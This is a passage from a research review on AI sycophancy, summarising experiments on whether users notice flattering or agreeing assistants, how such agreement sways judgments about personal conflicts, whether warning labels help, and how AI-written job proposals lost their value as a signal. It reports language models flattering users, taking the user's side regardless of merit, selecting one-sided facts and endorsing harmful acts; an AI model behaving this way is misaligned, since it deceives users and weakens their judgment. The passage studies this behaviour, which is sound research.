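Bo and colleagues' task also had right answers, and the students could see how well their program performed each time they ran it. But they couldn't tell from a poor score which piece of advice had caused it. A good score could also mislead them. In a sample of what the students saw, the income program was 97% accurate on its training data, so a student looking at that number would have thought it was nearly finished, but it found only 9% of the high earners in new data.

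One of the seven students who noticed the sycophancy said that wrong information is easy to identify if you know the field, but "in this experience, I can't really tell". Carro's result is compatible with Bo and colleagues' because people lose trust in an agreeable assistant when they can trace an error to a particular answer, which beginners often cannot do.

### Praise makes agreement look suspicious

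Neither experiment shows how people react when there is no right answer to check. Sun and Wang (2026) studied this in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, using a topic on which opinion was almost evenly divided. Each of the 224 participants, all in the United States, discussed self-driving cars for about six minutes with one of four versions of an assistant running on GPT-4o. Every version began with a balanced overview and then asked for the participant's opinion. Two versions went on presenting both sides. The other two took the participant's side, giving supporters only the benefits and sceptics only the risks. In each pair, one version praised the participant and the other kept a neutral, professional tone.

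Sun and Wang then asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, statements such as "the assistant adjusted its opinions to match mine." The average rating was 4.58 among people whose assistant had shifted and 4.01, about the middle of the scale, among those whose assistant had stayed balanced. The difference is statistically significant but small, considering that the shifting assistant had abandoned half of its own overview within minutes.

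Participants also rated the assistant's authenticity by saying whether it seemed artificial or insincere, or seemed to be pretending to please them. This comes close to asking about sycophancy directly. Higher scores mean the assistant seemed more authentic.

| | Stayed balanced | Shifted to the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| Praise | 4.03 | 3.55 |

On average, participants rated an assistant that shifted toward their view as no more or less authentic than one that kept presenting both sides. Shifting lowered the rating when the assistant also praised participants and raised it when the tone was neutral.

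These differences are all half a point or less, and the combined effect of tone and shifting explains only about 2% of the variation in the ratings (p = .033). This result comes from one topic and needs to be replicated. It is also unclear how strongly people perceived the praise. In the main study, they rated how complimentary the assistant seemed at an average of 4.97 with praise and 4.81 without, a gap too small to fit the significant result that Sun and Wang report. The gap was much larger in a pretest with 98 people, at 5.22 against 4.52.

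Sun and Wang conclude that shifting lowered trust when the assistant gave praise and raised it when the tone was neutral. Their evidence for this is less direct than their evidence about authenticity. They estimated statistically how much of the effect on trust came through authenticity, but people rated both after the same conversation, so the estimate cannot establish that one caused the other.

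The participants' comments support the idea that praise makes an assistant's agreeableness easier to notice. Among those whose assistant both praised them and shifted its position, 26 were sceptical about how agreeable it was, which is nearly half of the group if the 224 participants were split evenly among the four groups. One called it "VERY disingenuous" and compared it to a yes-man. Ten complained that its arguments added little. But one man in the same group thought the assistant had "pleasantly countered" his statements, although it had been instructed to support whatever he believed.

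Sun and Wang suggest that people take a single friendly signal at face value but suspect a motive when they get several at once. Praise combined with agreement scored worst, which is hard to explain if people simply rate an assistant as sincere when they like it. Liking could explain why agreement without praise scored well, but the combination should then have scored best.

If this pattern holds up, removing the flattery from an assistant could make its sycophancy harder to notice. In April 2025, users noticed the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, partly because its compliments were absurd. They would have shared fewer screenshots of an assistant that agreed just as readily but in a more businesslike tone.

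Agreement may also make people less inclined to look for problems. Sun and Wang measured resistance to the assistant by asking participants about irritation and critical thoughts, such as whether they found themselves looking for flaws in how it presented information. Participants scored lower when the assistant shifted to their side (2.09 against 2.75). This is what one would expect if people mostly look for flaws in views they oppose, but the score combines irritation with critical thoughts, so it doesn't prove that participants read less critically.

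### One-sided facts and the appearance of fairness

People's ratings of bias are not a useful way to detect sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. The experiments compared chatbots that validated people's views with chatbots that challenged them. People saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. Both kinds took a side, but people seem to have counted this as bias only when they disagreed with the chatbot.

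Even careful users could fail to notice that an assistant is agreeing with them. Suppose you believe that nine out of ten good arguments about a policy favour your side. An assistant that gives you nine arguments for your side and one against will seem accurate, while one that gives you five of each will seem slanted towards your opponents. You would recognise the first assistant as biased only if you already knew that your picture of the debate was wrong.

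Some participants may also have used "biased" to mean "unpleasant", since a chatbot that keeps challenging people can be tiresome. That would help explain the disagreeing chatbots' poor ratings, but not the more important result, that people saw no bias in the agreeing ones.

The experiments also found that people enjoyed the agreeing chatbots' validation. However, the one-sided presentation of facts, not the validation, made their views more extreme and more certain. These findings come from the first version of a preprint and concern short political conversations. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a less lopsided pattern for personal conflicts, with people calling agreeing and disagreeing models objective about equally often.

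If asked, people can usually tell that an assistant agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared agreeing, neutral and challenging assistants, and used participants' perceptions to help confirm that each came across as intended. But people tend to miss that the assistant would have agreed with them whether or not they were right.

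### What a user needs in order to see each cue

Some cues are easier to catch than others because they require less from the user. Users can notice open praise in a single reply, and they don't need to know anything about self-driving cars to find it odd that an assistant calls their opinion of them brilliant. They can notice a factual error if they know the answer or can look it up, as Carro's participants could.

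A shift of stance is harder to notice, because you have to remember what the assistant said before you gave your opinion. Sun and Wang's participants had read a balanced overview only minutes earlier, yet their ratings showed only modest awareness of the change. In ordinary use there may be no change to notice, because people often state their view in the first message, as the longboarder did, before the assistant has taken any other position.

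One-sided selection of facts is the hardest to catch because, as with the longboarder, only someone who already knows the missing facts can notice the omission. Similarly, the students in Bo and colleagues' study had some sense that the sycophantic chatbot offered fewer ideas, but they didn't know which other ideas it could have offered.

The evidence for this ranking is uneven. The claim about praise relies mainly on one experiment on one topic and on what happened in April 2025. Even so, about half of the participants who received both praise and agreement did not comment on it. The claim about one-sided facts rests on a much larger sample, but all of the conversations were political. No experiment described here has tested all of these cues on the same people.

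### Noticing and not minding

Someone who rates a sycophantic assistant highly may not have noticed the sycophancy, or may have noticed it and liked it. These cases need different remedies, but researchers usually can't tell which one occurred from a rating of trust or satisfaction.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four personas. The objective persona was told to put accuracy first and to hold its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it. The baseline had no extra instructions. The soft-sycophantic persona led with agreement and raised concerns gently, and the hard-sycophantic persona was told never to say that the user was wrong.

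Naveed and Fain first tested the personas without human participants. On general-knowledge questions with no pressure from a user, all four scored between 53% and 54%. In another test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the assistant's answers and argued for wrong ones, and the personas' accuracy diverged. The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of the personas, including whether a four-day working week should become standard. Afterwards, participants rated on five-point scales how respectfully the assistant had treated their view, how satisfied they were, and how much they trusted its information and reasoning. The table shows each persona's accuracy under pressure, along with its ratings as differences from the objective persona's.

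| Persona | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | +0.52 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | not significant |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | not significant |

Naveed and Fain found that participants liked the most accurate persona least. Participants gave similar ratings to the other three, a baseline and two sycophantic personas, whose accuracy ranged from about 60% to 9%. Neither sycophantic persona differed significantly from the baseline on any of these ratings.

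These results don't show that people can't tell a fairly reliable assistant from a very unreliable one, because the accuracy figures come from tests with a simulated user. The participants' own conversations were short, averaging 3.4 exchanges, and covered matters of opinion, so the hard-sycophantic persona had few chances to get a fact wrong. The baseline was also quite sycophantic, so participants may have had less to notice than the accuracy figures suggest. About 50 people used each persona, which was enough to detect a gap of half a point or more, but the study could easily have missed a gap of a quarter of a point.

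The ratings don't show that people prefer falsehoods either. In an international survey that Naveed and Fain cite, people making requests of AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. The objective persona was also instructed to skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers short, so participants may have disliked its bluntness more than its disagreement. Some of Sun and Wang's results support this explanation. People found an assistant fairly authentic when it praised them while presenting both sides, and 13 participants said they appreciated having their view acknowledged and then challenged.

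The personas made little measurable difference to people's final opinions. Participants changed their rating of a policy in 36% to 39% of discussions with each persona, but the groups were so small that a real difference of ten percentage points could have gone undetected. Participants' confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% of those with the baseline, but the evidence for an overall difference between personas was borderline after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

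They also had 198 other people draft two emails, ask one of the personas for feedback and revise their drafts. An AI grader scored the drafts from 0 to 5. Average scores rose by 0.24 to 0.34 points with every persona, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between personas. This null result is more informative than the one on opinions because it makes a difference of more than about 0.2 points from the baseline unlikely. People who used the objective persona added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, but the extra words apparently didn't help much.

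The emails were simple, however. One complained about receiving the wrong headphones and the other about noisy neighbours. Most participants also described their English as advanced, so they had little to gain from honest criticism. The beginners in Bo and colleagues' study had much more to learn from a correction and did far worse without one. Failing to notice sycophancy therefore matters more when someone has a greater need for disagreement.

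The best evidence that some people notice an assistant's agreement and don't mind it comes from their own comments. One student in Bo and colleagues' study said that a positive tone helped in "building rapport", and another found a friendly chatbot encouraging. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, some users who recognised ChatGPT's constant validation still valued it as emotional support. These comments show that such people exist, but not how common they are.

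Other people notice the agreement but attribute it to their own arguments. One man in Sun and Wang's study, whose assistant had shifted to his side in a neutral tone, saw that it was agreeing with him but did not think it was programmed to. He explained, "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars". Another participant thought it was fine for an AI to adjust its position as long as the user had valid arguments. That is a sensible principle, but these assistants had instructions to side with the user whatever the arguments were, and nothing in the conversation would have revealed this.

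These two men saw that the assistant agreed with them but misjudged how much its agreement was worth. A survey could easily count them as people who noticed and didn't mind, though neither had knowingly accepted flattery. They needed to know that the assistant would have agreed with the opposite opinion too.

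## Experiments on how far agreement sways people, and whether warnings help

The two men who thought they had persuaded their assistants lost nothing by it, since they were only discussing driverless cars. An assistant's agreement matters more when someone asks it whether they owe a friend an apology. Cheng and colleagues studied that situation in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026.

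The researchers first measured how often 11 language models endorse what users have done or plan to do, counting only replies that took a clear side. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. A third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature on a piece of work, and the models endorsed 47% of these.

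### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. They read a reply that either defended their behaviour or criticised it, as the forum's users had. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right, and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after an agreeing reply than after a critical one.

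| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply from a supposed human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

All six differences were statistically significant. The effects were smallest in the live chat, perhaps because people had already thought about their own quarrels. In an exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

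Participants rated the agreeing replies about 9% to 15% higher for quality. They trusted the agreeing source about 6% to 9% more and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions.

Two further results bear on whether warnings can help. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI wrote them all. People thought less of the reply when they believed it came from an AI, but it swayed them about as much. The researchers also detected no difference in effect between a warm defence of someone's behaviour and a machine-like one, so a user who discounts only friendliness would gain little.

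People who considered the adviser more objective were also more strongly affected by its agreement, which suggests that making it seem less objective might protect them. But Cheng and colleagues measured perceived objectivity and did not manipulate it, so the effect could run the other way, with people calling the adviser objective because its reply had convinced them they did nothing wrong.

### Agreement compared with criticism

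The comparison chatbot in the live experiment disapproved of what participants had done, and according to the preprint it was instructed to judge their conduct unjustified. The published percentages imply that people rated themselves at about 4.2 after talking to this chatbot and 5.2 after talking to the agreeing one. The experiment cannot show whether agreement raised the ratings, criticism lowered them, or both, because it does not tell us how people who had talked to neither chatbot would have rated themselves.

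Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They found that people often took neutral replies as approval, which would make a neutral comparison hard to interpret. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* still includes a neutral assistant, because affirming people and challenging them may each have their own effects.

The forum had given a verdict on who was right in the imagined disputes, but nobody could give one for the 800 real conflicts. Some of those participants had presumably behaved well, and the critical chatbot would have been as wrong about them as the agreeing chatbot was about the others. A chatbot that told everyone to apologise would increase willingness to repair, but its advice would fit the facts no better than the agreeing chatbot's.

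The experiment found that one short conversation can leave people with quite different views of their own conduct, depending on which side the chatbot takes. It doesn't show whether someone who is troubled by a quarrel would be better off not asking a chatbot about it.

### Agreement compared with no advice

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with 30 kinds of decision included the missing comparison, because participants made about a third of their choices without any chat. In those choices, people with opposite initial leanings were 1.03 standard deviations apart. Chatting with the ordinary assistant, although it was sycophantic, reduced that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Both sides moved towards the middle by almost the same amount.

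Much of this result's apparent conflict with Cheng and colleagues disappears when comparable conditions are compared. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic assistant differed from the ordinary one only in being instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. The share of its arguments that supported the user's side rose from 62% to 77%, and nearly all of the convergence vanished. The remaining reduction was 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

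Both experiments found that a more agreeable assistant leaves people closer to where they started than a less agreeable one does. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites supporting work by Li and colleagues, in which sycophantic replies significantly shifted the choices people made with AI help. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared an agreeable assistant with no assistant and found, surprisingly, that it usually wasn't worse in their 30 tasks. Cheng and colleagues, who studied people's own quarrels, didn't test that comparison.

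The settings also differ in how much the AI knew, which could matter. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants could open with a ready-made message describing the task, so the assistant knew roughly what they knew. In the quarrels, the chatbot had heard only one side. Cheng and colleagues found that agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, the information that people in a quarrel most need and are least likely to supply themselves.

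The views at stake were also different. In one of the 30 tasks, participants had $3 and could send some of it to a stranger. They clicked a button to say whether they were leaning towards sending a lot or a little, then talked to the assistant for about three minutes. Few people would have much self-respect invested in that click, whereas someone who has fallen out with a sister has usually spent days building a case. Conlon and Schwardmann expect sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or ego is involved. A moral element alone doesn't seem to be enough, since they found no significant difference between tasks with moral or social concerns and those without.

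The ordinary assistant appeared to push people further apart in only one of the 30 tasks, deciding how much to pay for two bags of coffee (p = 0.054). An assistant can't predict how much someone likes coffee, so this fits the idea that sycophancy is most harmful when the assistant has little to add. But one such result among that many tasks could easily occur by chance.

### Why an agreeable assistant can still change minds

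Conlon and Schwardmann found evidence against the idea that people saw through the agreement and recoiled from it. If people had done so, the more sycophantic assistant should have pushed them further from their leanings, but it did the opposite. Extra thinking time doesn't explain the result either, because the content of the conversations mattered and the effect was no larger in tasks where people thought for longer.

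Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users, besides learning things they had not considered, may partly discount the assistant's agreement, as an employer discounts a transcript full of top grades. If users expect an assistant to take their side, an objection from it carries extra weight, like the rare no from the agreeable assistant in the earlier table. People may make these adjustments without being able to describe them. But the experiment can't separate this discounting from learning something new.

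The share of supporting arguments was the part of sycophancy that best predicted how far people's views moved, ahead of agreement, and flattery was the weakest predictor. These results are consistent with Rathje and colleagues' results on political views.

On tasks with a correct answer, people became both more certain and more accurate after talking to the ordinary assistant, so some of their extra confidence was justified. The more sycophantic assistant increased certainty more but reduced errors less, although the difference in errors was not statistically significant in every analysis. People who judged the advice by how sure they felt would therefore have favoured the worse assistant.

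Participants slightly preferred the less sycophantic assistant. They rated the more sycophantic one 0.07 points lower for usefulness on a five-point scale and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred agreement, but the alternative they offered was a critical assistant. People may like being agreed with without wanting more agreement than they already get.

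How far these results apply to everyday use depends partly on whether the assistants were typical. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and about 65% were less one-sided than the ordinary assistant in the experiment. People who used AI at least weekly also moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users did. These findings don't suggest that the assistant was unusually restrained or that the results depended on novices. But all the conversations were short, and both assistants usually wrote only about two sentences at a time.

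### Three labels on an agreeing chatbot

If agreement can sway people about their own conduct, an obvious remedy is to warn them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tried this with 2,610 people who discussed a real conflict of their own. Everyone used the same version of GPT-4o, which had instructions to regard the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable. A quarter or so of participants saw no label. The others saw one of three banners above the chat for the whole conversation:

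- The basic label stated only that the chatbot was AI and not human.
- The sycophancy label added a warning: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The impact label repeated that warning and added that such behaviour has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

Effects are given as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. The basic label had no detectable effect on how people saw the chatbot. The other two labels lowered trust in the chatbot's integrity by 0.18 and 0.16, and each lowered trust in its competence and its perceived objectivity by 0.11. They also made participants less inclined to return to the chatbot. These participants still felt as understood, validated and cared for as people who had seen no label.

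These changes are small, and some of the evidence for them is weak. With about 650 people in each group, an effect of 0.11 should give a p-value of about 0.05. The paper reports p-values of about 0.05 for the sycophancy label but near 0.01 for the impact label, so the evidence for the impact label's effect may be weaker than it looks.

This table shows whether the labels changed what people thought of their own behaviour, which is the more important question. A positive number means the label worked as intended, making people feel less in the right or more willing to repair the conflict. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

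| Label | Less sure of being in the right | More willing to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Sycophancy | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Impact | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

None of the six effects is statistically significant. That alone doesn't show that the labels failed, because a study can miss a real effect. To allow for this, Ibrahim and colleagues registered in advance that they would treat a result as support for no meaningful effect only if the top of its interval fell below 0.15.

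Two of the six results pass that test: the effects of the basic and impact labels on willingness to repair. The interval for the basic label's effect on feeling in the right has an upper limit of 0.15 after rounding, which is too close to call. The other three intervals extend beyond 0.15, so those results are inconclusive by the researchers' own rule. Only one of the four tests of a label that mentions sycophancy supports the conclusion that the label made no meaningful difference. The abstract's wording, that the labels did not "reliably" reduce sycophancy's influence, is fair, but the results don't support the paper's later statement that the labels do not reduce it.

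### How large an effect could a label have had?

The chosen limit of 0.15 is best judged against the influence that the labels were supposed to counter. By a rough calculation from the confidence intervals in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, the gap between agreement and criticism was about 0.64 for feeling in the right and 0.26 for willingness to repair.

For feeling in the right, even the most favourable end of the intervals is about a third of that gap, so a label is very unlikely to have removed most of it. For willingness to repair, the sycophancy label's interval reaches 0.17, about two-thirds of the gap, so the label could have had no effect or quite a large one.

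Even a perfect label might not have closed either gap. Someone who read the warning and completely ignored the chatbot's agreement would return to the opinion they held before the chat, not the one a critical chatbot would have led them to. For example, if people who had talked to nobody rated themselves at 5.0, compared with 5.2 after agreement, ignoring the agreement would lower the rating by 0.2 points. That is a d of about 0.12, smaller than the effect the study was designed to detect. The study had no group that skipped the chat, so we don't know how much influence a label could have removed.

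The sycophancy and impact labels each lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11, and lowered people's sense of being in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 respectively. Only the effects on perceived objectivity were statistically significant, but the effects on both measures are nearly the same size. A difference in significance is not evidence that the effects differ, so it is too early to conclude that the labels changed people's perceptions but not their judgement.

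### Knowing about flattery and still responding to it

There are still good reasons to expect warnings about agreement to have little effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a label may change people's considered opinion of a chatbot while the feeling of being understood still influences them. The ratings fit this, since that feeling did not change. They also cite a 2010 study by Chan and Sengupta, *Insincere flattery actually works*, as evidence that flattery affects people's behaviour even when they recognise it as insincere. The study's subtitle refers to "dual attitudes", the idea that a person can revise a considered judgement of something but keep an automatic liking for it.

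Chan and Sengupta's result is a problem for the safeguard, because the people flattered in their study had noticed the flattery. However, the result comes from marketing research and concerned flattery between people. Thinking well of a flatterer is also different from believing that you were right in an argument with your brother.

People may also accept a warning but assume it applies to others, which psychologists call the third-person effect. Someone who is sure they're right could believe a banner saying that a chatbot may validate them when they're wrong, and still conclude that the chatbot is right this time.

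Another, less psychological explanation is that none of the labels told participants anything about the other person in the conflict. Someone might apologise only after learning how the other person saw the quarrel, and this chatbot was unlikely to tell them.

Ibrahim and colleagues report that in a study of political discussions by Marvel and Ju (2026), warning labels did not reduce sycophantic AI's ability to make people overconfident. This makes it less likely that the banners fell short only because personal quarrels are so emotional.

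California's Senate Bill 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI when a reasonable person might think it human. New York's Senate Bill S9051B, still a proposal when Ibrahim and colleagues cited it, would bar AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors. The California notice resembles the basic banner, the least effective of the three. But it is meant to stop people mistaking a machine for a person, and it may do that well even if it has no effect on sycophancy.

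### A warning before an argument

Warnings have worked better when the chatbot argues with people. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

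In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. Participants answered four questions about housing and chose which of two organisations with different approaches to development should receive a $100 donation. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 topics, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with xAI's Grok 4.5. Some of them learned from the warning which side the chatbot would take.

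Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Revealing the chatbot's side in the warning made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, the general warning reduced the change by 3.23 points on a 100-point scale and the specific one by 3.50. People apparently needed to be told only that the chatbot might be pushing them, since they could see the direction for themselves.

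The 48.1% figure may seem more precise than it is. The average reduction was 2.06 points, about a quarter of the 8.42 points that people moved on average without a warning. The two proportions differ because the averages weight topics differently, and persuasion varied greatly between topics. The warning clearly helped people resist persuasion, but it is less clear how much of a typical chatbot's influence it removes. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

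### More discerning or harder to move?

Orchinik and Rand's results do not show whether the warning improved discernment, because in both experiments every chatbot was trying to persuade.

Their chatbot also argued against the participant's initial view, except with people near the middle of the scale, for whom the researchers chose a direction at random. A warning that simply made people more stubborn would therefore have looked almost identical to one that helped them resist manipulation. Most of the topics had reasonable arguments on both sides, so it isn't clear that people who moved less ended up with better opinions.

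Orchinik and Rand offer one piece of evidence that the warning was more selective. Trust in generative AI as a whole fell by 0.83 points out of 100, which was not a significant drop. This suggests that a warning need not make people give up on AI. But someone can still trust AI in general while dismissing every argument in a particular conversation, including the good ones. The researchers call for work on making people more discerning rather than more sceptical, and on whether a warning would also weaken helpful persuasion.

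*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested a different kind of warning. In the experiment, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT for three rounds about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short message claiming that the AI was biased against their political party, and this made it less able to change their minds. Because ChatGPT was arguing against a false belief, the warning made it harder to correct that belief.

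Orchinik and Rand's warning may not have the same effect. An accusation of party bias encourages people to see the chatbot as an opponent, while a reminder that it may present one side could lead them to ask what the other side is. But this result shows that a warning can make people resist corrections as well as manipulation, so a fall in persuasion is good only if the persuasion was misleading them.

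### Why the warning studies do not settle the matter

The two main experiments differ in many ways besides whether they tested argument or agreement, so their results don't establish that warnings work against argument but not against agreement. That conclusion would make sense, since people may find it harder to distrust statements they agree with.

| | Labels on an agreeing chatbot | Warning before political persuasion |
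|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot did | Defended the user's conduct | Usually argued against the user's view |
| Subject | The user's own conflict | Housing and other public issues |
| Wording | It may validate you even when you are wrong | It may persuade, manipulate or favour one side |
| Placement | Banner above the chat throughout | Text to read before the chat |
| When researchers measured views | After the chat only | Before and after the chat |
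| Main outcomes | Feeling in the right, willingness to repair | Political attitudes and a donation |

Any of these differences could matter. People have to read past a notice placed before a conversation, but they can easily ignore a banner while typing about a painful quarrel. The political warning was also several sentences long and explained that a model might mislead by selecting what to present. The banners said the chatbot might agree too readily but didn't explain what that would look like. One-sided selection appears to sway people more than praise does, so the longer warning may have drawn attention to the stronger influence.

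Orchinik and Rand measured people's views twice, so they could allow for where each person started and had a better chance of detecting a small change. People differ widely in how guilty they feel about a quarrel, and a single rating at the end would have mixed those differences with any effect of the label.

They may have detected a change no larger than the one Ibrahim and colleagues couldn't confirm. If the standard deviation of political attitudes were 25 points, a reduction of 2.06 points would be a d of about 0.08, which is close to the 0.08 and 0.09 by which the sycophancy and impact labels lowered people's sense of being in the right. Much of the apparent contrast comes from reporting one result as a percentage of the persuasion that took place and the other as a fraction of the spread between people.

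Marvel and Ju's result offers some support for the view that agreement is harder to guard against, because they kept politics as the subject and still found that labels didn't help. But a warning could affect overconfidence without affecting whether people change their position, or the reverse.

Settling the question would take a single experiment that gave the same warning, in the same place, to people whose chatbot agreed with them, argued with them or presented both sides. The questions would need known answers, and the chatbot would need to be right about half the time. Participants would state their views and their confidence before and after the chat. Another group would answer without a chatbot, to show how much the chatbot influenced the others. If the warning helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, it would reduce movement towards wrong answers more than movement towards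 right ones.

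## Whether convincing text is a guide to true text

Someone who doesn't know enough to judge whether an answer is true can still judge how well it reads. Most people give some weight to this, and until recently they had good reason to, because clear writing on a difficult subject usually took effort and knowledge. Now anyone can get clear writing on any subject from a language model with almost no effort.

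Part of the habit involves very little reasoning. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, found that people are more likely to believe a sentence that is easier to see. They asked 229 undergraduates whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. Some appeared in blue or red, which stood out against the white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The colour was no evidence of whether a statement was true, but the students judged the harder ones true about as often as chance would predict and the easier ones significantly more often. The effect was small, with a d of about 0.13.

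Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily people take something in. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists other things that affect it, including print font, legibility of handwriting and familiarity of a speaker's accent. The colour experiment varied only how legible a sentence was, so it doesn't show how strongly a well-organised paragraph sways people.

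People probably learn from experience to link ease of processing with truth. A true statement tends to come up more often than any particular false one, and repetition makes a statement easier to process, so easy statements are more often true. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught participants to associate ease with falsehood instead, though this was harder when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast.

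### What good prose used to cost

There was also an economic reason why well-written text was useful evidence. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described how an action can reveal someone's ability if it is easier for able people than for others.

Suppose half of the freelancers who apply for a job are competent. Employers favour proposals tailored to the job, so sending one is worth an extra $5 to an applicant on average. A competent freelancer quickly sees what the job needs and can write a tailored proposal with $2 worth of effort, while an incompetent freelancer would need $8 worth. Only the competent freelancers therefore write them, and an employer can pick them out without understanding any of the technical detail.

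Now suppose a free tool writes tailored proposals for everyone. Competent and incompetent freelancers both send one, so an employer who reads one is still only 50% sure that its author is competent. The likelihood ratio has fallen to 1. Reading more carefully won't help, because both kinds of freelancer may send equally good proposals.

The signal worked only because incompetent freelancers found tailoring too expensive, so it would fail even before the cost reached zero. If a tool halved both costs, to $1 and $4, everyone could tailor for less than the $5 it would be worth to them.

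Real signals are less clear-cut. If half of freelancers are competent, and 80% of competent ones and 20% of incompetent ones used to write tailored proposals, a tailored proposal raised the chance that its sender was competent from 50% to 80%. If everyone now sends one, that chance stays at 50%, and an employer who still believes it is 80% is overconfident. The signal can also reverse. If 90% of incompetent freelancers use the tool to send polished proposals and only 60% of competent ones send anything as polished, a polished proposal lowers the chance to 40%.

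### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tests this argument with records from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a written proposal and a price. The study covers about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the site added its own AI tool for writing proposals in April 2023.

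Galdin and Silbert had a language model score freelancers' proposals from 0 to 18. Most of the score depended on tailoring, such as whether the freelancer had clearly read the job post and understood its goal. Proposals almost identical to another by the same freelancer got no credit for tailoring. Galdin and Silbert also used the site's logs to measure effort by the time between opening a job post and applying. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half.

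| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helped an applicant as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point, among those hired | +1.7 percentage points | 0.0 |

Before ChatGPT, employers favoured tailored proposals with good reason, since the people who wrote them were more likely to finish the job with a top rating. By 2024 that relationship had disappeared. The later estimate comes from only 1,659 hires, compared with 8,185 earlier, but the smaller sample doesn't explain the change, because the estimate's 95% confidence interval extends only roughly half a point either side of zero.

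Time spent on an application still predicted good work almost as well as before, but proposals no longer distinguished the careful freelancers. Proposals written with the site's AI tool scored 11.9 on average, and those that took longer scored lower.

*Making Talk Cheap* found that employers in its later data still valued tailored proposals a little over half as much as before, although the proposals no longer predicted how the job would go. Its abstract implies that employers stopped valuing them. Employers had noticed a change, since they began giving proposals less weight soon after ChatGPT's release. But the average employer in the later data posted fewer than two of these jobs, so most had little chance to learn from a bad hire.

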